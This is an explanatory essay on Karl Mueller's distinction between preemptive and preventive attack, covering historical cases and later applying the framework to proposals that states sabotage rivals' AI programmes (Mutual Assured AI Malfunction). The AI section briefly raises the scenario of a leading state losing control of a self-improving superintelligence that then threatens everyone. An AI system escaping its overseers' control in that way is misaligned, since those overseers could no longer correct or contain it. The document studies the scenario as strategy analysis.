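# Karl P. Mueller on Preemptive and Preventive Attack, and Its Application to AI

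## What separates preemptive from preventive attack

A preemptive attack is a first strike against an enemy that the attacker believes is about to attack. In a preventive attack, the threat is less immediate, but the attacker fights now because it expects to be in a worse position if it waits. Scholars and officials have long distinguished between the two, partly because international law generally permits preemption and forbids prevention. Karl P. Mueller, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, led a 2006 study of how they differ, what they share and when states choose either one.

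Mueller came to the subject from the study of air power and coercion, and was a professor at the US Air Force's School of Advanced Airpower Studies when he wrote an earlier article on military coercion. Nearly twenty years after the 2006 study, he turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that does a broad range of important tasks better than people and can improve itself. His chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is about how governments might avert attacks on AGI development. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller proposed a way for the United States to get through the arrival of AGI without a strategic disaster.

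The 2006 study grew out of a change in American policy. In September 2002, a year after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, the Bush administration published a National Security Strategy, the statement of security aims that US law requires from the president. It promised to act "preemptively" against terrorists and against "rogue states" seeking nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". Under the older definitions, much of this would count as prevention. Earlier American officials had distinguished between the two. NSC-68, a policy paper from the early Cold War, allowed for preempting a Soviet attack but ruled out preventive war as unacceptable to Americans.

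William Keller and Gordon Mitchell trace the confusion between preemption and prevention in the chapter *Preemption, Prevention, Prevarication*. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld used the two words almost interchangeably, and in their view this helped the administration by giving preventive war some of the respectability of preemption.

The Air Force sponsored RAND's *Striking First* (2006) because its planners needed to know what forces and intelligence they would need if the United States was going to strike first more often. Mueller wrote it with Jasen Castillo, Forrest Morgan, Negeen Pegahi and Brian Rosen. They asked when a first strike is worth considering, how large a part such strikes would play in future US policy, and how the armed services should respond. They did not set out to judge whether the new doctrine was wise.

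### First rather than second, sooner rather than later

Mueller and his co-authors say a preemptive attack rests on the attacker's beliefs that the adversary is about to attack and that striking first will turn out better than being struck first. Striking first may decide whether the attacker wins or loses, or it may only make the war less damaging. Their model case is June 1967, when Israel struck Egypt and then Syria to head off a coordinated assault. They call it arguably the only unambiguously preemptive war of the previous hundred years.

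The Pentagon's dictionary set a stricter test, requiring "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent". Mueller and his co-authors think this is too narrow for most analysis because it builds a legal justification into the definition. A state that strikes because an enemy attack looks likely but not certain may have broken the law, but its strike is preemptive in every other respect. They would also count a strike as preemptive if the enemy has irrevocably decided to attack, even if that attack is not imminent.

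Imminence still matters to them for a practical reason. Deterrence has almost no time to work if an attack is hours away, but plenty if it is years away, and other developments may head off the attack in the meantime. The threatened state can also wait and preempt later if nothing improves. So the case for attacking now is weaker the further off the expected attack is, even for a government that has given up on deterrence.

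A preventive attacker wants to fight now because it expects to do worse in a later war; striking first is secondary. Usually the military balance is shifting towards the enemy because its economy or arsenal is growing faster or it is about to acquire a powerful new weapon. A weakening ally can have the same effect. In 1914, German leaders saw Russia industrialising and their ally Austria-Hungary declining, and they believed that a major European war was coming anyway. Once the July crisis began, they had preemptive motives too. The US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 was also preventive, regardless of how Washington and London described it. For Mueller and his co-authors, it would have been preemptive only if Iraq had seemed poised to launch an attack that the coalition could not have preempted later.

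A preventive attacker does not have to be convinced that the enemy will attack. If a potentially aggressive neighbour is about to get nuclear weapons, the possibility that it will use them can be enough reason to attack.

The two kinds of attack also place different demands on leaders. Those considering preemption are under severe time pressure. The enemy forces that concern them already exist, so counting them is fairly straightforward, though not always easy. The enemy's intentions are harder to establish. Troops massing on a border may be preparing to invade, but they may also be a bluff or a precaution, and telling which often requires secret information that only spies or intercepted messages can supply.

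Leaders considering prevention have more time but a harder forecasting problem, because the capabilities that matter lie in the future. Mueller and his co-authors suggest that intentions may be the simpler part of the problem. Leaders can't obtain an enemy's war plans for ten years ahead, so they rely on general beliefs about rising powers, hostile ideologies or particular dictators. This makes a judgement easier to reach, but hardly more likely to be right. A general theory of how Russia or Iraq behaves is difficult to check against evidence before the war starts, and a government that already wants to strike can usually find a theory that supports doing so.

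### Anticipatory attack and its edges

The authors use the term *anticipatory attack* for both preemptive and preventive attack, meaning an offensive act with a defensive motive. They place such attacks on a continuum. At one end, a state tries to strike just before an enemy that is about to attack, and at the other, it acts against a danger that may be years off. An essay published by the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, sorts war strategies by motive and method, and it also groups preventive and preemptive war together as strategic offensives with defensive motives.

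The authors wanted the wider term for several reasons. Deciding on either kind of attack means comparing the results of attacking first with those of being attacked, while allowing for the chance that the enemy would never attack. The Bush administration had also blurred the meaning of "preemption" so much that the authors doubted officials would return to the older usage, and some cases did not fit clearly into either category.

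The most interesting of these is the distant threat that a state can stop only by acting at once. Israel believed it faced one in 1981 from Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. Iraq had no nuclear weapon and was not about to attack, so by the usual test any strike would be preventive. But the reactor was close to starting up, and the Israelis thought that bombing it after that would release an unacceptable amount of radioactive fallout. They had to decide quickly, as a preempting state does, even though the danger was still years away.

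A distant threat is normally a reason for patience, because the threatened state can always strike later. In such a case, however, the opportunity is closing, and waiting means giving up the strike for good. The deadline depends on the target's vulnerability and has little to do with its plans. American leaders faced something similar in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Mueller and his co-authors conclude that in cases like these the label is difficult to choose and may not matter much. That seems right for a government making the decision, though a closing opportunity doesn't show that the enemy would have attacked.

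Anticipatory attacks can also fall short of war. The authors count the 1990 assassination of Gerald Bull, an artillery designer who was building Iraq a "supergun" capable of hitting Israel, as an example. The attacker's identity may never become obvious in operations that small, which makes a wider conflict less likely.

They exclude two things from the category. One is opportunistic aggression, where a state picks a favourable moment for an attack whose underlying purpose is offensive. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 resembled preemption in its timing, but it served an offensive. Japan wanted to conquer Southeast Asia for the oil it needed to carry on its war in China, and it struck to cripple the American fleet before the fleet could interfere.

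They also exclude what they call operational preemption, which means acting within an ongoing war to forestall something the enemy is about to do. During the 2003 invasion, coalition aircraft hit Iraqi communications to keep Baghdad from ordering missile or chemical attacks. Those strikes were a choice about how to run the campaign, while the decision to invade was national policy and was preventive. The 2001 invasion of Afghanistan was neither preemptive nor preventive, because al-Qaeda had already opened hostilities. However, the wish to destroy al-Qaeda's bases before it could strike again was operationally preemptive.

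Mueller and his co-authors define preventive attack more narrowly than is common among political scientists, because they require a defensive motive. Jack Levy, whose 1987 article on declining powers is a standard reference, defines a preventive war as one that a state fights now to avoid the risk of fighting later in worse conditions. A state in relative decline may start such a war because it fears coercion or simply a weaker position. Mueller and his co-authors count an attack as preventive only if the state makes it to avoid being attacked later, so an attack meant only to halt decline does not qualify. They acknowledge that some theorists, including John Mearsheimer, see no real difference between defending a state's power and defending its security.

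Whether Pearl Harbor counts as a preventive attack depends on the definition. Mueller and his coauthors exclude it from their own category, but they report that most analysts list Japan's 1941 war on the United States among the great powers' preventive wars. The same disagreement arises over an attacker who fears a rival's growing power but doesn't expect an invasion. Mueller himself used a looser definition when he wrote about AI in 2025.

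Colin Gray, a strategist at the University of Reading who had advised the British and American governments, rejected the idea of a continuum and drew a much harder line in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines* (2007). For Gray, preemption is uncontroversial because it answers an attack that is under way or very credibly imminent. The enemy has already decided on war, and the victim can only try to disrupt the assault or absorb it. Preventive war is "a war of discretion", which a state chooses because it fears what will happen later. Beyond preventive war he places precautionary war, which a state fights on the mere suspicion that a threat might one day emerge.

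Gray's question, whether the enemy has already decided on war, is a good one, and it shows more quickly than a continuum does that the 2002 strategy passed off preventive war as preemption. But the attacker seldom knows the answer. A government watching an army mobilise has to act on a probability, which is a matter of degree. Gray's scheme also classes Osirak as a war of discretion, which is fair, since Israel could have held back, but it leaves out the deadline that made holding back so risky. His third category identifies something that Mueller and his co-authors include in prevention. They accept that a state may strike because an enemy merely might attack, and in the extreme case this becomes what Gray calls precaution.

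### The legal test and the political price

The UN Charter forbids member states to use or threaten force against one another, with two exceptions that could matter here. The Security Council may authorise an attack, but any of its five permanent members can block authorisation, and the Council could hardly act fast enough to help a state that needs to preempt. The other exception is self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers dispute whether those words ended an older customary right to act before being attacked. Mueller and his co-authors judge that most lawyers think the right survived, a view supported by how often states have acted on it.

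The traditional test for that right comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamboat used by rebels against British rule in Canada. In December 1837 British forces boarded it on the American side of the Niagara River, set it on fire and sent it over the falls. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later argued that self-defence requires a necessity that is "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". Lawyers who take the strict view read this as requiring an armed attack that is both imminent and certain, or as near certain as a future event can be. That rules out preventive attack, as well as preemption where the evidence is ambiguous. Any force must also be proportionate to the aim of defeating or removing the threat.

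Mueller and his co-authors think modern weapons have made the strict test archaic. Nobody knew that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were imminent until they were over, so under the strict test the United States could never lawfully have acted to stop them. Several scholars had proposed changes. Michael Schmitt's proposal, which bears most closely on the closing-window problem, would allow a state to strike at its last chance to foil an attack that is "almost certainly going to occur". He still requires near-certainty about the attack, but only the loss of the opportunity to stop it has to be imminent. Under his rule the Osirak raid would be lawful, assuming that Iraq would have attacked Israel once it had the bomb.

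Mueller and his co-authors think the proposal assumes too much. To use the exception, a state must know both that the enemy will attack and that there will be no later chance to stop it, and even the best intelligence services often know neither. The philosopher Michael Walzer proposed a less demanding standard, which would permit a strike when an enemy has shown an intent to injure and is actively preparing to do so, and when waiting would greatly increase the risk.

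None of these revisions had won general acceptance by 2006. The Bush administration's argument was in an even weaker position because it relied on the idea that a more terrible weapon justifies acting on less certain evidence. The authors thought this idea was legally defensible, but few if any legal scholars had endorsed it.

Gray, impatient with the whole discussion, held that preventive action is legal, "or legal enough", under the right of self-defence. He conceded that on this reading the law places no real constraint on a state's resort to force, which is a serious weakness in a legal argument. He also noted that American opinion had changed over time, and that Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, argued in 1914 for a much more flexible standard than Webster's.

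Mueller and his co-authors also doubt that law alone will stop a government that believes it faces a dire threat. Law has an indirect influence, because an attack that looks illegal tends to look illegitimate, and other governments may then refuse bases or the passage of troops and equipment. Such consequences affect what Mueller and his co-authors call first-strike advantage, which is how much better off a state expects to be if it attacks now than if the enemy attacks on its own terms. The political consequences of preventive attacks are usually worse than those of preemptive ones, since outsiders find a distant threat less convincing.

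Opinion of an attack can change afterwards. The Security Council, with the United States voting in favour, unanimously condemned Israel's Osirak raid in 1981. Ten years later, after the Gulf War had exposed the scale of Iraq's nuclear programme, many people thought Israel had done the world a service. The authors argue that this did not make the raid any more lawful, because legality depends on what a state could reasonably believe when it acted.

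## When states strike first: the 2006 account and its cases

A government that fears an attack must decide whether striking first is worth it, regardless of the strike's legal status. Earlier research explained when states feel tempted to strike first, but Mueller and his co-authors found that it gave leaders little help in weighing the benefits and drawbacks of a particular attack. They proposed a framework with two variables, first-strike advantage and the certainty of the threat. The second is how likely the enemy is to attack if nobody strikes it first, despite any efforts to deter it.

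### The two variables

Estimating first-strike advantage starts with a military judgment about how much striking first would help or, for a preventive attack, how far the balance of strength will shift before the enemy would choose to fight. The advantage may be large because striking first turns defeat into victory, or because it greatly reduces the losses in a war the attacker would win anyway. A small country with little room to retreat, such as Israel, usually has more to gain than the United States does.

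Political and moral considerations then change the estimate. Allies may withdraw support, voters may object, and leaders may find the act repugnant. These pressures can also favour an attack, as when a president expects voters to punish him for weakness. A strike that offers no military advantage seldom needs further discussion, but political objections may make even a militarily useful strike a bad idea.

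An enemy attack is certain only if the enemy is inclined to attack and nothing can divert it beforehand. Leaders may be unsure of this because their intelligence is poor and they don't know what the enemy has decided. They may also be unsure because the enemy hasn't decided yet, or because something could still change its mind. Better spying helps only with the first problem, which is usually the bigger one when an attack may be days away. The second is usually the bigger one when an attack may be years away.

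The choice is fairly easy when the likelihood of an attack and the advantage of striking first are both high or both low. Mueller and his co-authors identify two kinds of hard case. In one, an attack is likely but striking first offers only a small advantage. War would be terrible even on the best available terms, so a slim chance of avoiding it may be worth taking. They think this is a basic reason preemptive attacks are so uncommon. In the other, the threat is grave but uncertain, and the advantage of striking first is large, as when a hostile state is close to getting nuclear weapons, the typical example. Waiting could be disastrous, but attacking could start a war that would otherwise never have happened, and other governments will be hard to persuade.

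### The comparison with peace

The study presents its logic in words and diagrams. The formula and numbers below are a reconstruction of that logic and do not appear in the study.

Let S be the value to a state of continued peace, A the value of attacking first, B the value of being attacked, and p the probability that the enemy will attack. Assume that attacking is worse than peace but better than being attacked. A state that waits can expect pB + (1 − p)S. Striking pays only if A is greater than that, which means:

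p > (S − A) / (S − B)

Suppose peace is worth 0 and being attacked is worth −100. A successful first strike is worth −20, because even success brings losses, and a failed one is worth −100. With a 75% chance of success, the expected value of striking first (A) is −40, so striking first is better than waiting only if the probability of an enemy attack is above 40%. If the chance of success falls to 50%, A falls to −60 and the threshold rises to 60%.

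The study's main diagram plots first-strike advantage (A − B) against the certainty of the threat. It omits how much worse attacking would be than peace. Mueller and his co-authors say in a footnote that they left this out to keep the diagram simple, and that the diagram isn't a complete guide to decisions. Because of the omission, two cases at the same point on the diagram can call for opposite decisions. In the first example, the advantage is 60 and the threshold is 40%. If being attacked were worth −200 and attacking −140, the advantage would still be 60, but the threshold would be 70%.

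The threshold in the example also depends heavily on the assumption that a failed strike brings the full enemy attack. Under that assumption, if the enemy attack is less likely than the strike is to fail, no danger is terrible enough to justify striking. If a failed strike instead left the state in the same position as before, the threshold would drop to 20%, whatever the odds of success.

The formula also assumes that the state must strike now or never. A state that can wait for more information and still strike later should require a higher probability before striking today.

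### The twelve cases

Mueller and his co-authors examined twelve decisions made between 1945 and 2002. In eight of them the attack went ahead:

- Israel's Sinai campaign against Egypt in 1956
- the Six-Day War of 1967
- Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981
- the American invasion of Grenada in 1983
- Israel's failed attempt to assassinate the Hamas leader Khaled Mishal in Jordan in 1997
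- American and Albanian raids on Islamist militants in Tirana in 1998
- Jordan's crackdown on Islamists in the city of Ma'an in 2002
- an American drone strike on al-Qaeda members in Yemen in 2002

In the other four cases, leaders considered attacking and decided against it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1955, the missile sites in Cuba in 1962 or China's nuclear programme in 1963–64, and Israel did not strike first in October 1973.

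Mueller and his coauthors chose the twelve cases for their relevance to American policy, so eight out of twelve is not an estimate of how often states strike when they consider it. They warn against using the cases to estimate how often such attacks happen or succeed. The attacker or potential attacker was the United States or Israel in every case except Jordan's. They could not include secret operations that stayed secret, or threats that nobody thought worth discussing. They also left out the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which was too recent, and American deliberations over North Korea, which were still classified.

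### Five decisions

After 1945 a small group of American officers, officials and commentators wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a usable nuclear arsenal. The American monopoly was temporary, which seemed a strong reason to act quickly, but it gave a much smaller military advantage than most people supposed. The United States had only two atomic weapons at the end of 1945 and fifty in July 1948. In May 1949 a committee of senior officers reported that the planned atomic offensive would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. They did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing quickly into Western Europe. In 1955, when the American stockpile was far larger, another military assessment projected 60 million deaths from an atomic offensive, with no guarantee that it would destroy the Soviet nuclear force.

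The threat was uncertain and the American advantage was small, so this was one of the easier cases to decide. But military weakness cannot fully explain American restraint, because the size of the stockpile was so secret that most opponents of preventive war did not know how weak the American force was. President Truman himself had no formal briefing on it until April 1947. *Historical Trends on Preemption* attributes the restraint mainly to a strong moral aversion to starting wars, and Mueller and his co-authors also treat this as the main obstacle. The secrecy supports their explanation, since people who overrated the bomb still opposed using it.

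The **Cuban missile crisis** is harder to classify. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed launch sites for Soviet medium-range missiles, which analysts expected to be ready within a week. President Kennedy's advisers considered air strikes and an invasion. The military could not guarantee that bombing would destroy every missile, and any that survived might be fired at an American city. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which left time to bargain. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles in return for Kennedy's public promise not to invade Cuba and his private promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

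Mueller and his co-authors present Cuba as a fairly certain threat with a small first-strike advantage. Their own case history fits this badly. They write there that the United States in effect had no first-strike advantage, and that an unprovoked Soviet attack from Cuba seemed unlikely. The missiles were nearly certain to be working soon, but their use was not. The crisis makes more sense once the value of peace is included. Kennedy's advisers thought that accepting the missiles would damage American credibility, weaken the US position over Berlin and outrage voters, so doing nothing looked harmful even if no missile was ever launched. But a strike risked nuclear war, so almost any other way of removing the missiles was worth trying first.

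**Israel in 1967** is the study's example of an easy choice, because the threat was highly certain and striking first offered a very large advantage. Egypt had moved troops into the Sinai, demanded that UN peacekeepers leave and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel had a well-rehearsed plan to destroy the Egyptian air force on the ground, and Prime Minister Levi Eshkol believed the first five minutes of a war would decide it. He still held the army back for more than two weeks, mainly because the United States opposed a first strike. By early June American opposition had softened, so attacking would do Israel less political harm, and it attacked on 5 June.

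An Egyptian attack was less certain than the study's framework suggests. Its case history quotes a historian who reports general agreement that Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, neither wanted nor planned a war and was practising brinkmanship that got out of hand. If so, Israel's strike, the standard example of preemption, may have been a response to an attack that was never coming. Israel could not have known this at the time, and Nasser put the chance of war at over 50% once he closed the Straits.

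In October 1973 Israel had better evidence of a coming attack and decided not to strike. Its intelligence service had called war improbable until the night before, when a trusted Egyptian source warned that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day. The chief of staff wanted to bomb Syrian airfields and missile batteries first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, saying, "If we strike first, we won't get help from anybody." She was thinking of American help. Washington was not convinced that an attack was coming, and Israel could not have proved it after striking first.

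The threat to Israel was at least as certain in 1973 as in 1967, but striking first offered less advantage. Israel now depended more on American arms, and the territory it had taken in 1967 gave it room to absorb an attack. Israel's decision not to strike first led to a longer war and more Israeli casualties, but Mueller and his co-authors think it made sense, partly because the Arab governments had limited aims. They are more critical of the Israeli air force, which, despite warnings from political leaders, had planned on being allowed to strike first again.

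Israel's attack on Iraq's **Osirak** reactor belongs to the second kind of hard case. In 1979 Israeli intelligence estimated that Iraq could test a crude nuclear device by 1985. A few such weapons could destroy Israel, and Israeli leaders doubted that they could deter Saddam Hussein. The government disagreed mainly over the diplomatic consequences of an attack. Opponents feared losing American aid and reuniting the Arab states against Israel, while supporters pointed out that an Iranian raid on the reactor in September 1980 had caused little protest. The cabinet approved the attack by ten votes to six. In June 1981 eight F-16s flew more than 650 miles, destroyed the reactor and returned safely.

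Prime Minister Menachem Begin knew that the raid could only delay Iraq, by his estimate for about five years. The delay was still worth having because a single raid against an exposed target demanded little of Israel. A failed raid would also have been much less dangerous than a failed strike on Cuba, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon to retaliate with. On the reconstruction above, this considerably lowers the threshold for attacking.

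Mueller and his co-authors place the 2003 invasion of **Iraq** in the same category as Osirak, but with a weaker case for acting. They judge that the threat was probably both less likely and less severe, and no deadline was approaching after which an attack would become impossible, so the United States could have waited for better information. The invasion promised a permanent solution, which a raid could not offer, but Iraq turned out to have neither a large chemical and biological arsenal nor a substantial nuclear programme.

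### Beliefs, and the wider record

Leaders act on the probabilities and payoffs they believe in, which can be badly wrong, so the framework can explain why a government attacked without showing that it was right to. The German leaders who feared Russia's rise before 1914 overestimated how fast its economy was growing, and they gave too little weight to how much faster German military power was growing than that of Russia's ally France. They also shared the general belief that modern weapons favoured the attacker, which trench warfare soon disproved. The closing window they feared was at least partly imaginary, but their belief in it helped to start the war.

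The historical record Mueller and his co-authors review suggests that governments usually hold back from striking first. The political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three preemptive wars since 1815: the First World War, China's attack on UN forces in Korea, and the Six-Day War. Some scholars would exclude the First World War, arguing that alliance commitments mattered more than the urge to strike first. Reiter thinks such wars are rare because leaders know a crisis can create pressure to preempt, and they use diplomacy to avoid a war that neither side wants.

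Stephen Van Evera, who studies the causes of war, replied that there have been more such wars than Reiter counts, and that although they were few, they were devastating and could happen again. The two positions are largely compatible, because Reiter's count is evidence about how often preemption happens, while Van Evera worries about how bad it is when it does. A low count also can't show how close other crises came to preemption.

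Preventive wars are more common. The study lists eight among the great powers since 1792:

- France against Austria in 1792
- Prussia against Austria in 1866
- Prussia against France in 1870
- Japan against Russia in 1904
- Germany against Russia in 1914
- Britain and France against Germany in 1939
- Germany against the Soviet Union in 1941
- Japan against the United States in 1941

This list uses the looser definition common among political scientists, and several of these wars would not qualify under the study's own, stricter one. The First World War is on both this list and Reiter's because German leaders had both preventive and preemptive motives.

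Even so, Richard Ned Lebow found that states often let such opportunities pass. By the logic of preventive war, Germany should have attacked Russia well before 1914, but domestic pressures and concern for its reputation held it back. Randall Schweller argued that democracies in particular rarely start preventive wars. Mueller and his co-authors found this claim increasingly doubtful after Iraq, and Lebow's German example suggests that non-democracies sometimes hold back too.

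### What the study predicted

In 2006 Mueller and his co-authors expected the United States to consider striking first more often than before, but rarely to carry out large attacks. Leaders would still fail to recognise many threats in time, and many strikes would still achieve too little to justify the political damage. American strength also made first strikes less necessary, since a powerful country can usually deter or defeat an attacker. The war in Iraq had tied down American troops and damaged the credibility of American intelligence. They expected any first strikes to be mostly small and, where possible, secret. A research brief by Morgan, Castillo and Mueller, *What is the Future of Striking First in U.S. National Security Strategy?* (2006), likewise forecast that American military power would not change to match the new rhetoric. The full study noted, however, that an act of nuclear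 terrorism could make Americans much more willing to attack.

They also predicted that governments building nuclear weapons would make their programmes harder to hit. Preventive attacks would frighten some states, most likely the weaker ones, into giving up their programmes, and convince others that they needed nuclear weapons to deter the United States. They contrasted Libya, which abandoned its programmes after the invasion of Iraq, with Iran, which had been less willing to do so. If Washington treated preventive attack as acceptable, other countries would probably resort to it more often.

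Iraq's response to the Osirak raid is the 2006 account's main evidence that targets become harder to strike. Saddam Hussein rebuilt the programme at scattered, well-hidden sites, using several methods of producing bomb material. American planners knew of only a few of these sites during the 1991 Gulf War. Begin had wrongly assumed that his successors could simply repeat the raid.

It is less clear whether the raid slowed Iraq at all. It destroyed the existing facilities, and some people infer that without it the West would have faced a nuclear-armed Iraq in 1990. But Mueller and his co-authors, citing work by Richard Betts and by Reiter, note that the raid may also have made Saddam more eager to get the bomb and more willing to spend money on it. If he had not invaded Kuwait, Israel might well have faced an Iraqi bomb later in the 1990s with no chance of a second raid. A strike that is a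 complete immediate success can therefore be worth much less than it appears, because of how the enemy reacts.

The same doubt applies to Iran, which in 2006 seemed to the authors the only other country poised to develop nuclear weapons within a few years. They thought an American government was unlikely to launch a major preventive attack merely to slow the Iranian programme, because lasting success would normally require occupying the country. The strikes on Iran's nuclear programme that began in June 2025 bear directly on that judgement. By the study's reasoning, their value depends on how long they delay the programme and on whether Iran rebuilds it where bombs can't reach, as Iraq did after 1981.

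## Whether a state would attack a rival's AI program

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments would sabotage a rival's AI projects rather than accept a decisive disadvantage, and that this threat could keep the peace. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

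### The case for MAIM

They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think a state might reach it quickly by having AI do all of its AI research, a process they call an intelligence recursion. Suppose one AI does world-class research at 100 times human speed and its owner runs 10,000 copies. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. A rival that started a few months behind might never catch up.

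Such a rival would have reason to fear that the leader might use its superintelligence to invent weapons that cancelled out the rival's nuclear deterrent, and then dictate terms. It would also have reason to fear that the leader might lose control of the AI, which could then threaten everyone. This second fear makes the argument much stronger, because the leader can't remove it by promising to behave well.

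Hendrycks and colleagues expect worried states to start with spying and move on to covert sabotage of rival AI projects. If that failed, these states might launch open cyberattacks on data centres and power supplies, then physical strikes, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, and that the leading state could do little to protect itself. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as normal and cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get at it.

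The authors expect stability because every government can foresee all this. A state that knows its rivals will disable any bid for dominance has little reason to make one, so the threat works even without a treaty. To keep the standoff stable, they think governments should make clear how they would respond to each provocation, build data centres far from cities, allow inspections and agree not to fortify their facilities. They want the standoff to allow time for better verification, and don't expect it to last for decades.

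Supporters of MAIM label the sabotage inconsistently. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "preventive" in their abstract but write of "preemptive" attacks elsewhere. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, describes MAIM as "AI preemption" and compares it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Under the 2006 distinction, the sabotage is preventive, because a state that is training a powerful model is not about to attack anyone, even if it is about to gain the means to do so.

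Whether an attack is called preemptive or preventive matters because preemption has a much better legal standing. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. Their case does resemble Osirak in that rivals could lose their chance to act long before they know whether they are in danger, because a state that already has superintelligence may be able to block any attack.

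### Objections and replies

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND replied the same month in a commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Mazarr later restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They found the threat hard to believe, because the United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets and neither could hit the other's without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for when to attack. They feared that both sides watching each other so anxiously would create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

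They also doubted that the threat would deter anyone. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halted its own AI development would suffer essentially the same "loss of the program" as one that was attacked. On that view a state has little to lose by racing, because an attack would leave it where restraint would have, and if it reaches superintelligence first, it can stop its rivals from attacking.

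A state that leads in AI can't rely on threats to retaliate in kind to deter an attack on its programme. In his September 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller compares this to chess, where a losing player may be willing to trade a rook for the opponent's queen. If China had the weaker AI programme and each country wrecked the other's, China would be relatively better off. This supports the claim that a state might resort to sabotage, but it undermines the idea of a mutual balance, since the leader has far more to lose. To deter the weaker side, the leader would have to threaten something that side values more than its own AI programme.

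Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM never depended on retaliation. The prospect that others will disable its project should restrain a state, whether or not it can identify the saboteur. As for the loss of the programme, they would not ask a rival to give up AI altogether. They would direct the threat at especially dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so a state that complied could keep most of what it had. A state that pursued those methods anyway would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research and make its intentions plainer.

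This is a good answer to an objection that treats the choice as all or nothing, but it works only if outsiders can tell a recursion from ordinary research. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that counting chips and data centres misses advances in algorithms and model design. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Spies would also have to follow many laboratories at once, perhaps during a breakthrough that took only days. The spying itself could cause trouble, because it is hard to tell an agent who is monitoring a rival's progress from one who is stealing its secrets.

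Arnold worries that Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake this for a dash to superintelligence, or that it might miss a real breakthrough. He also describes a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first, which would be preemption in the strict sense. So a policy of preventive sabotage could create preemptive motives as well.

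Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility would be a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they propose would improve it. They cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive an attack would have to be.

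The race itself does create much of the uncertainty, but a government committed to sabotage has more ways to turn a bad estimate into a conflict. The comparison with cyberattacks is also weaker than it looks, because an AI's recursive self-improvement would happen out of sight inside a company's data centres, whereas everyone notices when a power grid goes down.

### Mueller's own analysis

Mueller's later work focuses more on what would lead a government to attack than on whether MAIM is a good policy. In July 2025 he published *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, which sets out a typology of responses, mainly preventive ones. He considers both a state whose rival is about to win the race and a state that has won it and faces challengers. In the abstract, republished by RAND under the Spanish title *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera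 hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, he writes that uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how close the danger is.

In that paper he lists four capabilities that advocates of AGI expect it to provide:

- military and cyber power that other states cannot defend themselves against
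- defences that make its owner invulnerable, particularly to a large nuclear strike
- explosive economic growth that shifts the balance of power
- means of controlling information that can manipulate a rival's political system

The first two would worry a rival because they would make it much safer for the leading state to start a war. Economic growth could leave the rival far behind even if nobody ever attacked it.

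Also in July 2025, Mueller, Zachary Burdette, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak published *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. In his September chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller explains why a motive is not enough to cause an attack. AI would first have to make leaders more interested in using force, through insecurity, overconfidence or something else. Deterrence would then have to fail, with leaders deciding that attacking was a good idea despite the risks. War is rare even though hostility between states is common, and Mueller sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. He expects major wars to remain the easiest to deter. Smaller attacks are harder to deter because they look cheaper and safer and are easier to hide.

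To cover those smaller attacks, Mueller defines preventive attack more loosely than the 2006 study did. His definition includes any action a state takes, by armed force or by associated means such as cyberattacks, to weaken an adversary before an "anticipated or potential conflict" or to eliminate a threat altogether.

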